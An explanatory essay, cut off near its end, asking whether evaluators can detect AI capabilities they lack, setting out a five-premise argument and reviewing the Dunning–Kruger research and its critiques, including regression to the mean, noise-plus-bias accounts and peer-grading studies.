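# Can evaluators detect capabilities they themselves lack?

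## What detecting a capability involves

A capability evaluation is an attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can and cannot do. The main users of the results are developers and regulators, who decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations, which decide whether it can take over some of their work (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). The evaluator may be a person, a team or another AI model. Evaluators increasingly have to test models whose knowledge or abilities they don't share, and it is disputed how well anyone can detect an ability they lack.

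Someone who cannot play chess cannot tell whether a chess program's move is a strong sacrifice or a blunder, but they can still measure how well the program plays by recording its results against opponents with published ratings. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, converts those results into an estimate of strength. A program that scores ten points out of eleven against opponents rated 2,400, for example, has performed at about the level of a 2,800 player. If the program also writes commentary on its games, the same person has no results to count and cannot tell whether a remark is deep or only sounds deep.

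### Ability, performance and two kinds of error

Most of the models being evaluated are language models. A language model takes in a string of text fragments and scores every fragment in its vocabulary as a possible next one. A computer picks a fragment, adds it to the string and repeats the process to produce answers, essays and program code.

A capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. Performance is what the model does on a particular test in a particular set-up. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they leave open how far a model is an agent. The word "reliably" excludes luck. In their example, a model that picks every text fragment at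 random has some chance of answering any question correctly, but it can do almost nothing.

Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room, Kevin may misjudge many vases even though he has the skill, and an evaluator who relies on his score will miss it. If Kevin has instead seen all these vases before and remembers their labels, he will get every one right even if he can't otherwise tell real vases from forgeries. In that case, the evaluator will credit him with a skill he lacks.

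| | The evaluator reports the ability | The evaluator reports it as absent, or as weaker than it is |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the ability** | Correct report | Missed ability (Kevin in bad light) |
| **The model lacks it, or has it to a lesser degree** | Over-credited ability (Kevin with memorised vases) | Correct report, if the evaluator has the degree right |

Evaluators can just as easily over-credit a language model. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

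The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes two biases that can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. Anthropomorphism means reading human-like tendencies too easily into a model's output. Anthropocentric bias means overlooking or dismissing a capacity because the model does not achieve it in a recognisably human way, or holding models to standards that humans would not meet either.

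It is harder to confirm that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Reliable success under varied conditions is good evidence of an ability, but failure has more than one explanation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two open problems. One is how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input. The other is how to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has the ability but fails because nobody invoked it correctly. In practice, a claim that a model cannot do something often means only that no attempt has succeeded so far. Missed abilities are also hard to count, because an evaluator usually learns of one only when a later test reveals it.

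### What the evaluator has to be able to do

Three competences matter for detection: doing the task, recognising good work, and devising a test that would reveal the ability. An evaluator can have some of these without the others. The person with the chess program can neither play nor judge a move, but has a workable test. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), the source of much of the argument below, mentions basketball coaches, who may understand the game thoroughly but be unable to dunk, and art appraisers, who make a living evaluating fine calligraphy that they know they could not produce. A chess grandmaster might judge every one of the program's moves correctly and still underrate the program because they ran it on a slow machine with one second per move.

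Tests are especially hard to devise for abilities that few people have. The usual test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Whoever builds one has to specify in advance what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin think some abilities may be hard to test this way, including those that most humans lack and therefore understand poorly, such as making new discoveries in science or mathematics.

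An evaluation uses these competences in four steps: choosing what to test, getting the model to show it, marking the result, and inferring from the marks what the model can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), instead groups its draft practices under three headings: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. That division suits automated tests, where a fixed rule marks the results, but marking needs its own step when the model may know more than the evaluator.

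The evaluator has to decide which ability to test and which tasks to use as evidence of it. Someone who tests Kevin on Yuan dynasty vases learns how well he spots Ming forgeries only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough, and judging that takes some knowledge of vases. The chess program's assessor has to decide which opponents to invite and whether to look at anything besides play. Abilities that never occur to the evaluator are left out at this stage.

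Getting the model to show an ability is called elicitation, and the term covers the prompts, tools, computing time and training that an evaluator uses to do it. For the chess program, it includes the speed of the machine and the time per move. For a language model, it includes the wording of the question, the software the model may use and the amount of text it may produce before it answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, concludes that if a capability claim leaves out how the evaluator elicited the ability, it is a claim about only one testing configuration.

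Marking does not always require a knowledgeable judge. According to Carro and colleagues, a human or an AI system must assess the answers when success has no mathematical definition and nobody has labelled the correct answers beforehand. Winning at chess can be defined mathematically, for example, but the quality of chess commentary cannot. Labelled answers still depend on knowledge, because somebody had to know the correct answers to write them down. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a method for profiling what models can do in particular applications, and treats the quality of free-text answers as having no hard check. When the method cannot verify a capability, it reports this instead of presenting a judge's opinion as a measurement.

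Even when every answer is graded correctly, evaluators still have to infer ability from the grades. They observe only performance on specific tasks, and each task draws on several abilities. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, therefore argues that they have to infer an ability from a variety of results, and that doing this well takes a detailed understanding of that ability. Much current practice skips this step. *Position* (2025), which proposes that AI evaluation borrow from educational testing, criticizes evaluators for treating benchmark scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. In the crudest version, which Harding and Sharadin present in order to reject, an evaluator asks the model one question in one set-up and concludes that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

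None of the four steps, choosing, eliciting, marking and inferring, requires the evaluator to perform the task. But an evaluator who can't perform it can still get the evaluation wrong if these steps depend on the same knowledge as performing the task well.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that detecting a capability takes the same knowledge as having it comes from research on metacognition, which is judgement about one's own knowledge, skill or thinking. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills that make people competent in a domain are often the same skills they need to evaluate competence in it, "one's own or anyone else's". In their example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same skills as recognising one.

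1. The knowledge that people need to do a task well is the knowledge that they need to judge it.
2. People who lack this knowledge therefore misjudge performance, both their own and that of people who are better than they are.
3. They do not know that they misjudge it.
4. AI models exceed their evaluators in some domains, and evaluations rest on the evaluators' judgement.
5. The resulting errors run towards missing abilities.

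If all five premises hold, evaluators will systematically underrate models more capable than they are and will not notice. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

A correlation between performing well and judging well would only weakly support premise 1, since attention or general intelligence could improve both. Experiments that teach people a task and then find them better at judging other people's attempts would provide stronger support. Researchers would also have to look for good judges who cannot perform the task themselves. Kruger and Dunning wrote that the link "often" holds. They expected it in domains such as grammar and logic, where knowing the subject makes a person good at it, but not where performance depends on something else, such as physical skill. Each domain therefore needs its own evidence. Results about grammar may not carry over to programming, for example, where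 a person can run the code and see what happens.

The best-known evidence for premise 2 is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that low scorers on a test overestimate their results more than high scorers do. But that finding is about how people judge themselves, and an evaluator judges someone or something else. Testing the premise requires studies in which people of differing skill mark other people's work, including some better than they could produce, and researchers check the marks against an independent standard. The studies must also distinguish judges who mark everyone too low from judges who cannot tell good work from bad. Judges who mark too low may still rank the work correctly, and an evaluator can correct their marks if the error is constant, but no such correction is possible for judges who cannot tell the difference.

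Premise 3 concerns confidence, which matters because someone who knows they misjudge can call in an expert, or can count wins instead of judging moves. To find out whether judges know this, researchers have to ask them how sure they are and compare the stated probabilities with how often their judgements prove right. Kruger and Dunning noted that people who lack a skill don't always overestimate themselves. Most people readily recognise that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, because overestimation requires at least enough knowledge to suggest an answer. Evaluators who lack a capability could be overconfident about judging it or could recognise that they can't, and studies of students taking grammar tests cannot settle which.

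Premise 4 combines a claim about models with a claim about evaluations. Comparing models and humans on the same tasks can support the claim about models, provided the humans resemble the people who evaluate models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that models' capabilities for biochemical misuse have surpassed those of PhD-level experts on some benchmarks. It also reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this arrangement. Supporting the claim about evaluations requires tracing how each result was produced and which steps involved judgement. When an AI model marks the results, its knowledge directly affects the marks, and people have to decide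 how far to trust them.

Premises 1 to 4 leave the direction of the errors open. A judge who cannot follow a correct proof may reject it; a judge who cannot find the hole in a faulty one may accept it. A formal definition makes the gap visible. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, describe an evaluator *e* that puts questions to a model *g* and then accepts or rejects it as a genuine case of some capability *μ*. They measure how well the evaluator can tell the model from the real thing by the difference between two probabilities:

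|Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts *μ*]|

An evaluator who accepts every answer and one who rejects every answer both score zero on this measure, because neither distinguishes good answers from bad. But the first credits the capability to every model that lacks it, while the second misses it in every model that has it. Testing Premise 5 therefore requires separate counts of how often evaluators reject good answers and how often they accept bad ones. For abilities that went untested or that the set-up failed to bring out, it also requires a second evaluation of the same model, with better tests and elicitation, to compare with the first evaluator's report.

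## The Dunning–Kruger effect and the dispute over it

The evidence for premise 2, as far as it concerns judging oneself, comes mostly from studies in which people take a test and then estimate how well they did. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, low scorers overestimate themselves most. Researchers have replicated this effect in hundreds of studies, according to the University of Bath, but psychologists and economists disagree about what causes it. Low scorers may be worse than other people at judging their own performance. But the pattern would also appear if everyone had the same vague and rather flattering idea of how they had done.

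Kruger and Dunning attribute the effect to a dual burden. A student with a mistaken idea of grammar chooses wrong answers on a grammar test, then relies on the same idea to check them. People generally choose the answer that looks most reasonable to them, so a student who cannot detect the mistakes will assume that most of the answers are right. Kruger and Dunning thus claim both that low scorers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and that this causes them to overestimate their results. The first claim could be true even if low scorers overestimate themselves for some other reason.

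### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with Cornell undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored the students on how closely their ratings matched those of seven professional comedians. They had left out an eighth comedian, whose ratings did not agree with the others'. In another study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the US law school admission test, and in a third, 84 students answered 20 grammar questions.

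The remaining 140 students solved ten card problems known as Wason selection tasks. A typical problem shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and gives the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to pick the cards that could break the rule, here the A and the 4.

All the students estimated their percentile, meaning the percentage of their peers they had outdone. In every study except the one on jokes, they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table shows the results for the bottom quarter of scorers in each study.

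| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Right answers | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic (20 questions) | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | 84 | 10th | 61st | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Card problems (10) | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 | 5.5 |

The groups were small, with 11 people in the bottom quarter of the logic study. The error also looks larger in percentiles than in the number of questions. Kruger and Dunning summarise their results by saying that people in the 12th percentile placed themselves in the 62nd. An article in Scientific American points out that the bottom quarter of any group outscores 12.5% of it on average, so any estimate near the middle produces a large gap. On the grammar test, the bottom quarter overestimated their score by fewer than four questions out of 20.

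Students in the top quarter underestimated their percentiles. On the logic test they scored in the 86th percentile and guessed the 68th, and on the grammar test they scored in the 89th and guessed the 70th. They estimated their raw grammar score almost correctly, at 16.9 against an actual 16.4. Kruger and Dunning conclude that these students misjudged their peers, assuming that the others had found the test as easy as they did. After grading some other students' tests, they raised their estimates of their own percentiles.

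After the test in the card-problem study, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of the students a short lesson in solving such problems and the other half an unrelated task of about ten minutes. All the students then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The trained students also lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, and their estimated percentile on the test from the 51st to the 32nd. The untrained students in the bottom quarter slightly raised their estimate of how many they had solved, from 5.8 to 6.3.

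Because participants were randomly assigned to the lesson, the difference cannot be a statistical artifact of selecting low scorers. This is good evidence that knowing how to solve these problems enables people to judge answers to them. However, one rule solves all ten problems, so the lesson worked almost like an answer key. Even top scorers, who had solved every problem, became more confident after it and raised their estimated percentile from the 78th to the 87th. Most subjects are too complex for ten minutes of teaching to turn the worst performers into accurate markers.

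The card problems also show how people can miss their own errors, because following a rule consistently made them confident whether or not the rule was correct. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, describes a later analysis of the students who had applied one rule to all ten problems. Of these, 28 had used the right rule and scored ten, while eight had used a wrong rule and scored zero. Both groups thought they had solved between eight and nine.

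### Regression to the mean

Critics of the dual-burden account point to regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme score on one measure to be less extreme on any imperfectly related measure. Self-estimates and test scores never correlate perfectly, because scores depend partly on luck and people know only roughly how they did. On average, low scorers will therefore appear to overestimate themselves and high scorers to underestimate themselves, even if everyone has the same degree of insight. If everyone is also somewhat optimistic, the low scorers' error grows and the high scorers' error shrinks.

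A worked example with invented numbers shows how far this goes. Suppose that test scores follow a bell curve and are expressed as standard scores, so that the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Self-estimates have the same spread, and they correlate 0.3 with test scores at every skill level. Everyone adds 0.4 standard deviations of optimism. The average self-estimate of people with test score *x* is then:

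0.3*x* + 0.4

The bottom quarter has a mean score of about −1.27. Its average self-estimate is 0.3 × (−1.27) + 0.4, or about 0.02, which is just above the middle of the group.

| Quarter, by test score | Mean score | Average self-estimate | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | 0.02 | 12th–13th | 51st |
| Second | −0.32 | 0.30 | 37th–38th | 62nd |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.50 | 62nd–63rd | 69th |
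| Top | 1.27 | 0.78 | 87th–88th | 78th |

The estimated percentiles are approximate. They come from converting each quarter's average self-estimate into a percentile. Averaging individual people's percentiles instead would leave the bottom quarter near the 51st percentile but put the top quarter nearer the 71st.

The result looks much like the 1999 charts, although everyone in the example has equal insight. The bottom quarter places itself about 38 percentile points too high, and the top quarter about 9 points too low (or 16, with the other way of averaging). Kruger and Dunning had considered regression to the mean and rejected it as a full explanation, partly because it should produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the bottom quarter in their studies was nearly four times as far off as the top. Their reasoning is sound for regression alone, but adding the same optimism for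 everyone, as in the example, is enough to make the errors lopsided.

Krueger and Mueller made this case in *Unskilled, unaware, or both* (2002). (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the original study.) They replicated the effect and tested several variables that might link low scores to inflated self-estimates, but none did. When they removed either the regression or people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, the errors at the two ends became equal in size. The same happens in the worked example. Without the optimism, the bottom and top quarters are each wrong by 0.89 standard deviations, in opposite directions. With a perfect correlation, which removes the regression, everyone is wrong by 0.4.

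Patrick McKnight, a psychologist at George Mason University, produced a chart similar to Dunning and Kruger's by randomly generating both the scores and the self-assessments of imaginary students. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, an article from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes his simulation and concludes that the effect may not be a real flaw in human thinking, since a psychological effect should not be reproducible from random data.

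This goes too far, because random numbers represent people whose estimates have nothing to do with their results. If real people were like that, the lowest scorers really would greatly overestimate themselves, and nobody would have any insight into their own performance. The simulation does show that the chart alone is not evidence that low scorers have less insight than high scorers. McKnight also objects to the term "regression to the mean", which he reserves for repeated measurements of the same thing, but the arithmetic is the same for any two measures that correlate imperfectly.

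Dunning replies that calling the effect regression to the mean only relabels it, because the weak correlation between people's estimates and their results still needs an explanation. The example assumed a correlation of 0.3 without explaining it. Real correlations can be low because the test measures skill badly, because people know little about how they did, or both.

### Correcting for luck on the test

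Luck matters because most studies use the same score twice, once to sort people by ability and once to work out how far they overestimated themselves. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". Suppose a student's exam score is *x* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is skill and *e* is luck, and the student's prediction is *y*. The apparent overestimate is then:

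*y* − *x* = (*y* − *s*) − *e*

Bad luck means a negative *e*, which lowers the student's score and raises the apparent overestimate by the same amount. The bottom quarter always contains more than its share of unlucky people, so it will seem overconfident even if its members judge their skill perfectly.

Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2015), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, correct for this with a second measure of skill. They had economics students predict their exam grades and also collected the students' grade averages. A grade average *z* reflects much the same skill as the exam but not the luck of that particular day. Economists call such a measure an instrumental variable. It lets them calculate how overestimation changes with skill:

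slope = Cov(*y* − *x*, *z*) / Cov(*x*, *z*)

Here Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Exam-day luck is unrelated to the grade average, so it drops out of both covariances. A negative slope means less skilled students overestimate more. Feld and colleagues still found a negative slope, but the relationship was significantly weaker than without the correction. They may have corrected slightly too much, because students know their grade averages and may base their predictions on them, which would make the remaining effect look smaller than it is.

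Dunning reports that in another college class, the bottom scorers' overestimation hardly changed after he and his colleagues estimated how unreliable the exam was and adjusted for it. The more scores depend on luck, the more of the apparent overconfidence this correction should remove. Some remained in both studies, so luck on the test does not fully explain it.

These corrections don't test the dual-burden account, however. Even if the scores in the worked example measured skill perfectly, the bottom quarter would still place itself near the 51st percentile, because everyone's self-estimates would still be equally vague. Removing luck from the scores can therefore establish that less skilled people really do overestimate themselves more, but not that they have less insight than others.

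### Hard tasks and default guesses

People who are unsure how they did have to start from a default guess. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) proposed that this guess depends on how hard the task feels. On an easy task nearly everyone guesses high, so high scorers are about right and low scorers badly overrate themselves. On a hard task nearly everyone guesses low, so low scorers are about right and high scorers badly underrate themselves. This account is known as "noise plus bias", where the noise is everyone's uncertainty and the bias is the shared default.

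Burson, Larrick and Klayman gave people easy and hard versions of trivia quizzes and a word puzzle in three studies, and Dunning acknowledges that the results largely supported their argument. Low scorers became the more accurate group when the test got harder, which would be odd if their inaccuracy came from a lack of insight. Moore and Healy describe a related pattern across experiments on overconfidence, in which people overestimate their scores on difficult tasks but wrongly believe that they did worse than others.

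Dunning objects first that trivia questions, unlike logic problems, often leave people without even the partial knowledge that overestimation requires. Participants in these studies did rate themselves below average on every task, which is unusual. His second objection is that Burson and colleagues' explanation applies to percentile estimates, since a student may know that a test felt hard without knowing that everyone else found it hard too. It can't explain why low scorers also overestimate the number of questions they got right, as they did in Kruger and Dunning's studies and in later ones.

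The second objection is stronger, but it leaves room for default guesses of another kind. Dunning himself found, in work with Joyce Ehrlinger, that people rely heavily on what they already believe about their talents. The two researchers gave students a ten-question reasoning test. They told some students that it measured abstract reasoning, which the students thought they were good at, and others that it measured computer programming skill, which the students thought they lacked. Both groups took the same test and did equally well, but those told it measured abstract reasoning thought they had answered 10% more questions correctly and placed themselves 12 percentile points higher.

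In a follow-up, the label made no difference when students heard it only after finishing. Hearing it beforehand seems to have made the same problem feel more or less familiar as they worked. A student with a mistakenly high opinion of their reasoning would therefore overestimate their score even on questions they found difficult. This is a plausible source of the bias in the noise-plus-bias account, and it does not require low scorers to be worse than others at noticing mistakes.

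### Whether low scorers have less insight

If low scorers really have less insight into their ability, the data should show patterns that neither regression nor shared optimism would produce. Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for two such patterns in 2020, in a sample from the general population. First, if less able people know less about their ability, their self-estimates should be spread more widely around the average for their level. The researchers checked this with a standard test for unequal scatter. Second, if less able people can hardly tell how able they are, the line relating self-estimates to measured ability should be nearly flat at the bottom and steeper towards the top. In the worked example, the scatter is equal and the line is straight.

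A paper whose title calls the Dunning–Kruger effect "(mostly) a statistical artefact" (quoted in the blog post *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, 2021) found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had. In 2024 Gignac described the effect's influence as negligible and confined to a limited segment of the population.

Other data point the other way. Ed Nuhfer and colleagues, also critics of the effect, compared people's scores on a science literacy test with their self-assessments. Experts and novices overestimated themselves about equally often, and only 5–6% of people fitted the description "unskilled and unaware of it". But Nuhfer told the McGill Office for Science and Society that the experts' errors fell within a narrower range. This smaller scatter is what we would expect if experts had greater insight into their own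 ability.

In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) repeated Gignac and Zajenkowski's analysis with a nationally representative sample from a British birth cohort study. To reduce the influence of luck, they measured ability by combining 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16. For self-assessment, they used what participants had said at 10 and 16 about how clever they were and how well they did at school. Self-assessments followed measured ability more closely among the more able, as the dual-burden account predicts. Men tended to overestimate themselves and women to underestimate themselves, but the Dunning-Kruger effect did not differ by gender. Because participants judged their general ability as children rather than a set of answers, the study bears more on people's self-image than on their ability to spot mistakes.

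In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) give the most detailed defence of the view that low and high performers differ in insight. They repeated the grammar and logic studies online with 3,515 and 3,543 participants respectively, using 20 questions with five options each. On average, participants got 10.2 grammar questions right but thought they had got 12.5 right. In logic, they got 9.5 right but thought they had got 10.9 right.

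Jansen and colleagues then modelled each participant as a rational person who starts with a belief about their ability, notices which answers seem right, and updates the belief accordingly. Let *p* be the probability that a person answers a question correctly, given their ability and the question's difficulty, with some allowance for lucky guesses. Let ε be the probability that they are mistaken about whether they got it right. The probability that they think they got it right is then:

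(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*)

The first term covers right answers that they recognise as right, and the second covers wrong answers that they take for right. If ε is 0, they always know whether an answer is right, and if it is 0.5, they do no better than chance. Low scorers can overestimate themselves without lacking this insight. In simulations with ε at 0, they still do so, and high scorers underestimate themselves, because a rational person with limited evidence gives some weight to their earlier belief about their ability.

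To test whether ε, the chance of misjudging an answer, depended on score, the researchers compared a version of the model in which ε was the same for everybody with one in which it fell steadily as scores rose. The second version fitted better in both studies. Between someone with no right answers and someone with a perfect score, the estimated ε fell from 45% to 35% for grammar and from 50% to 35% for logic. Plotting the results by quarter, as Kruger and Dunning had done, would have hidden this because the two versions look almost the same with only four points on the chart.

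The statistical evidence for the better version is strong. On a standard measure that penalises extra complexity, it beat the other version by 29 points in grammar and 49 in logic, and statisticians commonly call a difference of more than ten very strong. But it reduced the total squared error of the predictions by only about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic, so a dependence of insight on skill explains very little of why individuals misjudge their scores. Few participants had very low or very high scores, where the two versions differ most. Participants also estimated only their totals, without marking individual answers, so the researchers had to infer ε from the shape of the curve.

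In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) measured people's insight into their individual answers. They gave 151 current and former university students visual puzzles, each showing a grid of shapes with one piece missing and two candidates to fill the gap. A first set of 48 puzzles measured skill. A second set of 90 measured performance, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of these. Using separate sets meant that the same answers weren't used to calculate both skill and overestimation. The Dunning–Kruger effect still appeared. Less skilled participants tended to overestimate their percentile more (correlation with skill −0.57), and also their score (−0.43).

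The confidence ratings allowed the researchers to separate three things that a single overall estimate mixes together:

- **Sensitivity** is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. It rose strongly with performance, with a correlation of 0.66.
- **Efficiency** is how well the person does this given how much information they had for answering in the first place. It showed no clear relation to performance (a correlation of −0.13, with a range of uncertainty that included zero).
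- **Bias** is a person's average level of confidence, whether they are right or wrong. It rose with performance, with a correlation of 0.30, so poor performers were less confident than good ones.

Someone who half-understands a puzzle has little information for choosing an answer or for judging how confident to be in it. According to McIntosh and colleagues, this is enough to explain why poor performers had lower sensitivity, and poor performers were no worse at using the information they had. When the researchers analyzed how low skill could lead to overestimation, the low scores themselves accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the three measures accounted for very little. Poor performers scored lower, but their overall estimates did not fall by as much. The researchers consider the dual-burden account refuted.

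The Dunning–Kruger account explains overestimation poorly. But Jansen et al. and McIntosh et al. agree that low scorers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though they disagree about whether this contributes to the Dunning–Kruger effect. The argument about evaluators depends only on the point of agreement, since an evaluator who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones is a poor marker whatever the reason. Both studies are limited as evidence for this argument. The participants in the puzzle study had all been to university, and the puzzles were of similar difficulty, so the results may not hold for people with serious misconceptions, such as the students who applied a wrong rule to every card problem.

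### The claim that the more able are more overconfident

Dawson and de Meza (2026) conclude in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that overconfidence increases with ability, the opposite of what Kruger and Dunning concluded. Their theory predicts this because the bad decisions that overconfidence causes do less harm to capable people, who also benefit more from being thought capable. For example, a nearly expert driver with too much confidence is less likely to crash than a novice with the same confidence. Excessive confidence can therefore be a credible signal of ability, as a peacock's tail is of health.

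Dawson and de Meza, in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, begin their statistical argument with the usual complaint about luck in test scores. They explain that researchers can avoid this problem by grouping people by the score they expected instead of the score they got. But expectations also vary at random, so the people with the highest expectations include many who happened to guess too high.

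If we group the imaginary people in the worked example by self-estimate instead of score, those in the top quarter place themselves near the 95th percentile but score near the 65th, and those in the bottom quarter place themselves near the 19th but score near the 35th. The confident now look overconfident, whereas the incompetent did when we grouped the same people by score. Both patterns come from the same weak correlation between self-estimates and scores.

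Dawson and de Meza therefore use a method that treats the randomness in scores and the randomness in expectations equally. They apply it to one of the largest modern replications of the original experiments, with several thousand participants. They do not name the replication in that article, though Jansen and colleagues' public data would fit the description. They find that people with high expectations performed better and were also more overconfident overall. In its announcement, the University of Bath describes this more strongly, as a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger claim. *Psychological Review* accepted the paper in May 2026, and there seems to be no published reply yet.

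How convincing this is depends on what counts as randomness. One simple way to treat self-estimates and scores alike is to compare their spreads. In Jansen and colleagues' grammar study, self-estimates had a standard deviation of 3.91 and scores had one of 3.40. If random error explained all the mismatch between them and affected both in equal proportion, each extra point of skill would go with about 1.15 extra points of self-estimate, so overestimation would rise with skill. In the worked example, where the spreads are equal, this calculation correctly shows that everyone is equally optimistic. Dawson and de Meza's own method may be more elaborate, but the same question about randomness applies to any method of this kind.

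Some of the mismatch between people's scores and their estimates is real misjudgment, not measurement error. A weak student who sincerely believes they did about average has misjudged their performance. If a researcher treats that belief as random variation and removes it, the remaining figures describe a general tendency towards optimism or pessimism rather than how wrong individuals are. Both are legitimate things to study. With only one score and one estimate per person, researchers cannot tell how much of the scatter comes from luck on the test, careless guessing, or real ignorance. To separate these, they would need repeated tests and repeated estimates from the same people.

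### What survives the dispute

Low scorers clearly overestimate their performance in the raw data, and they seem to believe their own estimates. Dunning and his colleagues offered students $30 for estimating their score on a logic test to within 5%, and $100 for getting it exactly right. These students estimated no more accurately than students who were offered nothing, and nobody won the $100. At a college debating tournament, teams in the bottom quarter thought they were winning nearly 60% of their matches when they were winning 22%.

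Students have also lost exam points by acting on such beliefs. Before a final exam, the economist Paul Ferraro let students exchange exam points for a kind of insurance. One policy took ten points and returned 20 if the student finished in the bottom half of the class. The other took four points and returned eight if the student finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Twice as many students chose the second policy, although the first covered twice as much of the class and returned more points. Over 80% of those who chose the second finished in the bottom half and got nothing back.

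The evidence for general overconfidence also survives the criticism, and even the strongest critics of the Dunning–Kruger effect rely on it. In the 1999 studies, the average student claimed to be between the 61st and 71st percentiles, depending on the test and the question. People other than low scorers are also unaware of their own omissions. When Deanna Caputo and Dunning asked people to find words in grids of letters, participants thought they had missed 18 words on average, when they had missed 154. However, overconfidence depends on the task and the measure. Students who took the 1999 logic test overrated their standing, but their estimates of their own scores were almost exactly right on average, at 13.3 compared with an actual 12.9.

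Researchers still dispute whether low scorers also have a deficit in metacognitive skill. Large samples suggest that any such deficit is small, and the best direct measurement showed no sign of it once researchers accounted for how much people knew. Evaluators could misjudge work beyond their own knowledge simply because they lack information, even without a metacognitive deficit.

The research on self-assessment also doesn't support premise 5, that evaluators are more likely to overlook abilities than to see ones that aren't there. Low scorers credit themselves with ability they lack. High scorers do underrate their standing, but partly because they overestimate their peers. Students in the bottom quarter also guessed too high when Dunning and his colleagues asked them to estimate their classmates' average score.

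## Judging people more skilled than oneself

Kruger and Dunning tested premise 2 on judgements of other people in a second phase of their grammar study, under the heading "It Takes One to Know One".

### Grading other students' tests

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters, and all 17 low scorers and 19 high scorers came. Each received five tests completed by other students and estimated how many questions each of those students had answered correctly. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's scores, and the returning students knew this.

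On average, the low scorers' marks correlated 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the high scorers. Low scorers were wrong by a total of 17.4 questions over the five tests, or about 3.5 per test, while high scorers were wrong by 9.2, or about 1.8 per test. The less skilled graders were less accurate, but they could still tell better tests from worse ones to some extent. Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say* goes too far in describing incompetent people as "inherently unable to judge" the competence of others.

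Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference. Kruger and Dunning grouped the graders by their own scores on an earlier test, then measured how accurately they graded other people's tests. Luck on the earlier test would have put some capable students among the low scorers and some weaker ones among the high scorers, making the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

The study was also small. It shows only a correlation between skill and accurate marking, because nobody taught the graders any grammar between the two phases. Kruger and Dunning reported the size of the marking errors but not their direction, so it is unclear whether the low scorers marked too high or too low.

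After grading, the students looked at their own tests again and could revise their self-ratings. The high scorers corrected theirs upwards. The low scorers had now seen better work than their own, but they did not lower their estimates and if anything raised them slightly, probably because they took the better answers for mistakes.

Online courses in which students mark each other's assignments provide much more data. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech et al., 2013) analysed about 63,000 such marks from a course on human–computer interaction. Students who had done better on an assignment tended to mark it more reliably, and one of the paper's models for correcting the marks uses this relationship.

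### Perfect tests that look average

Dunning later turned to how people judge work better than their own. In *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), he describes the problem of the "flawed evaluator", in which most people who judge expertise have flawed expertise themselves and so fail to recognise genius in others. He and Jeremy Cone called this the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

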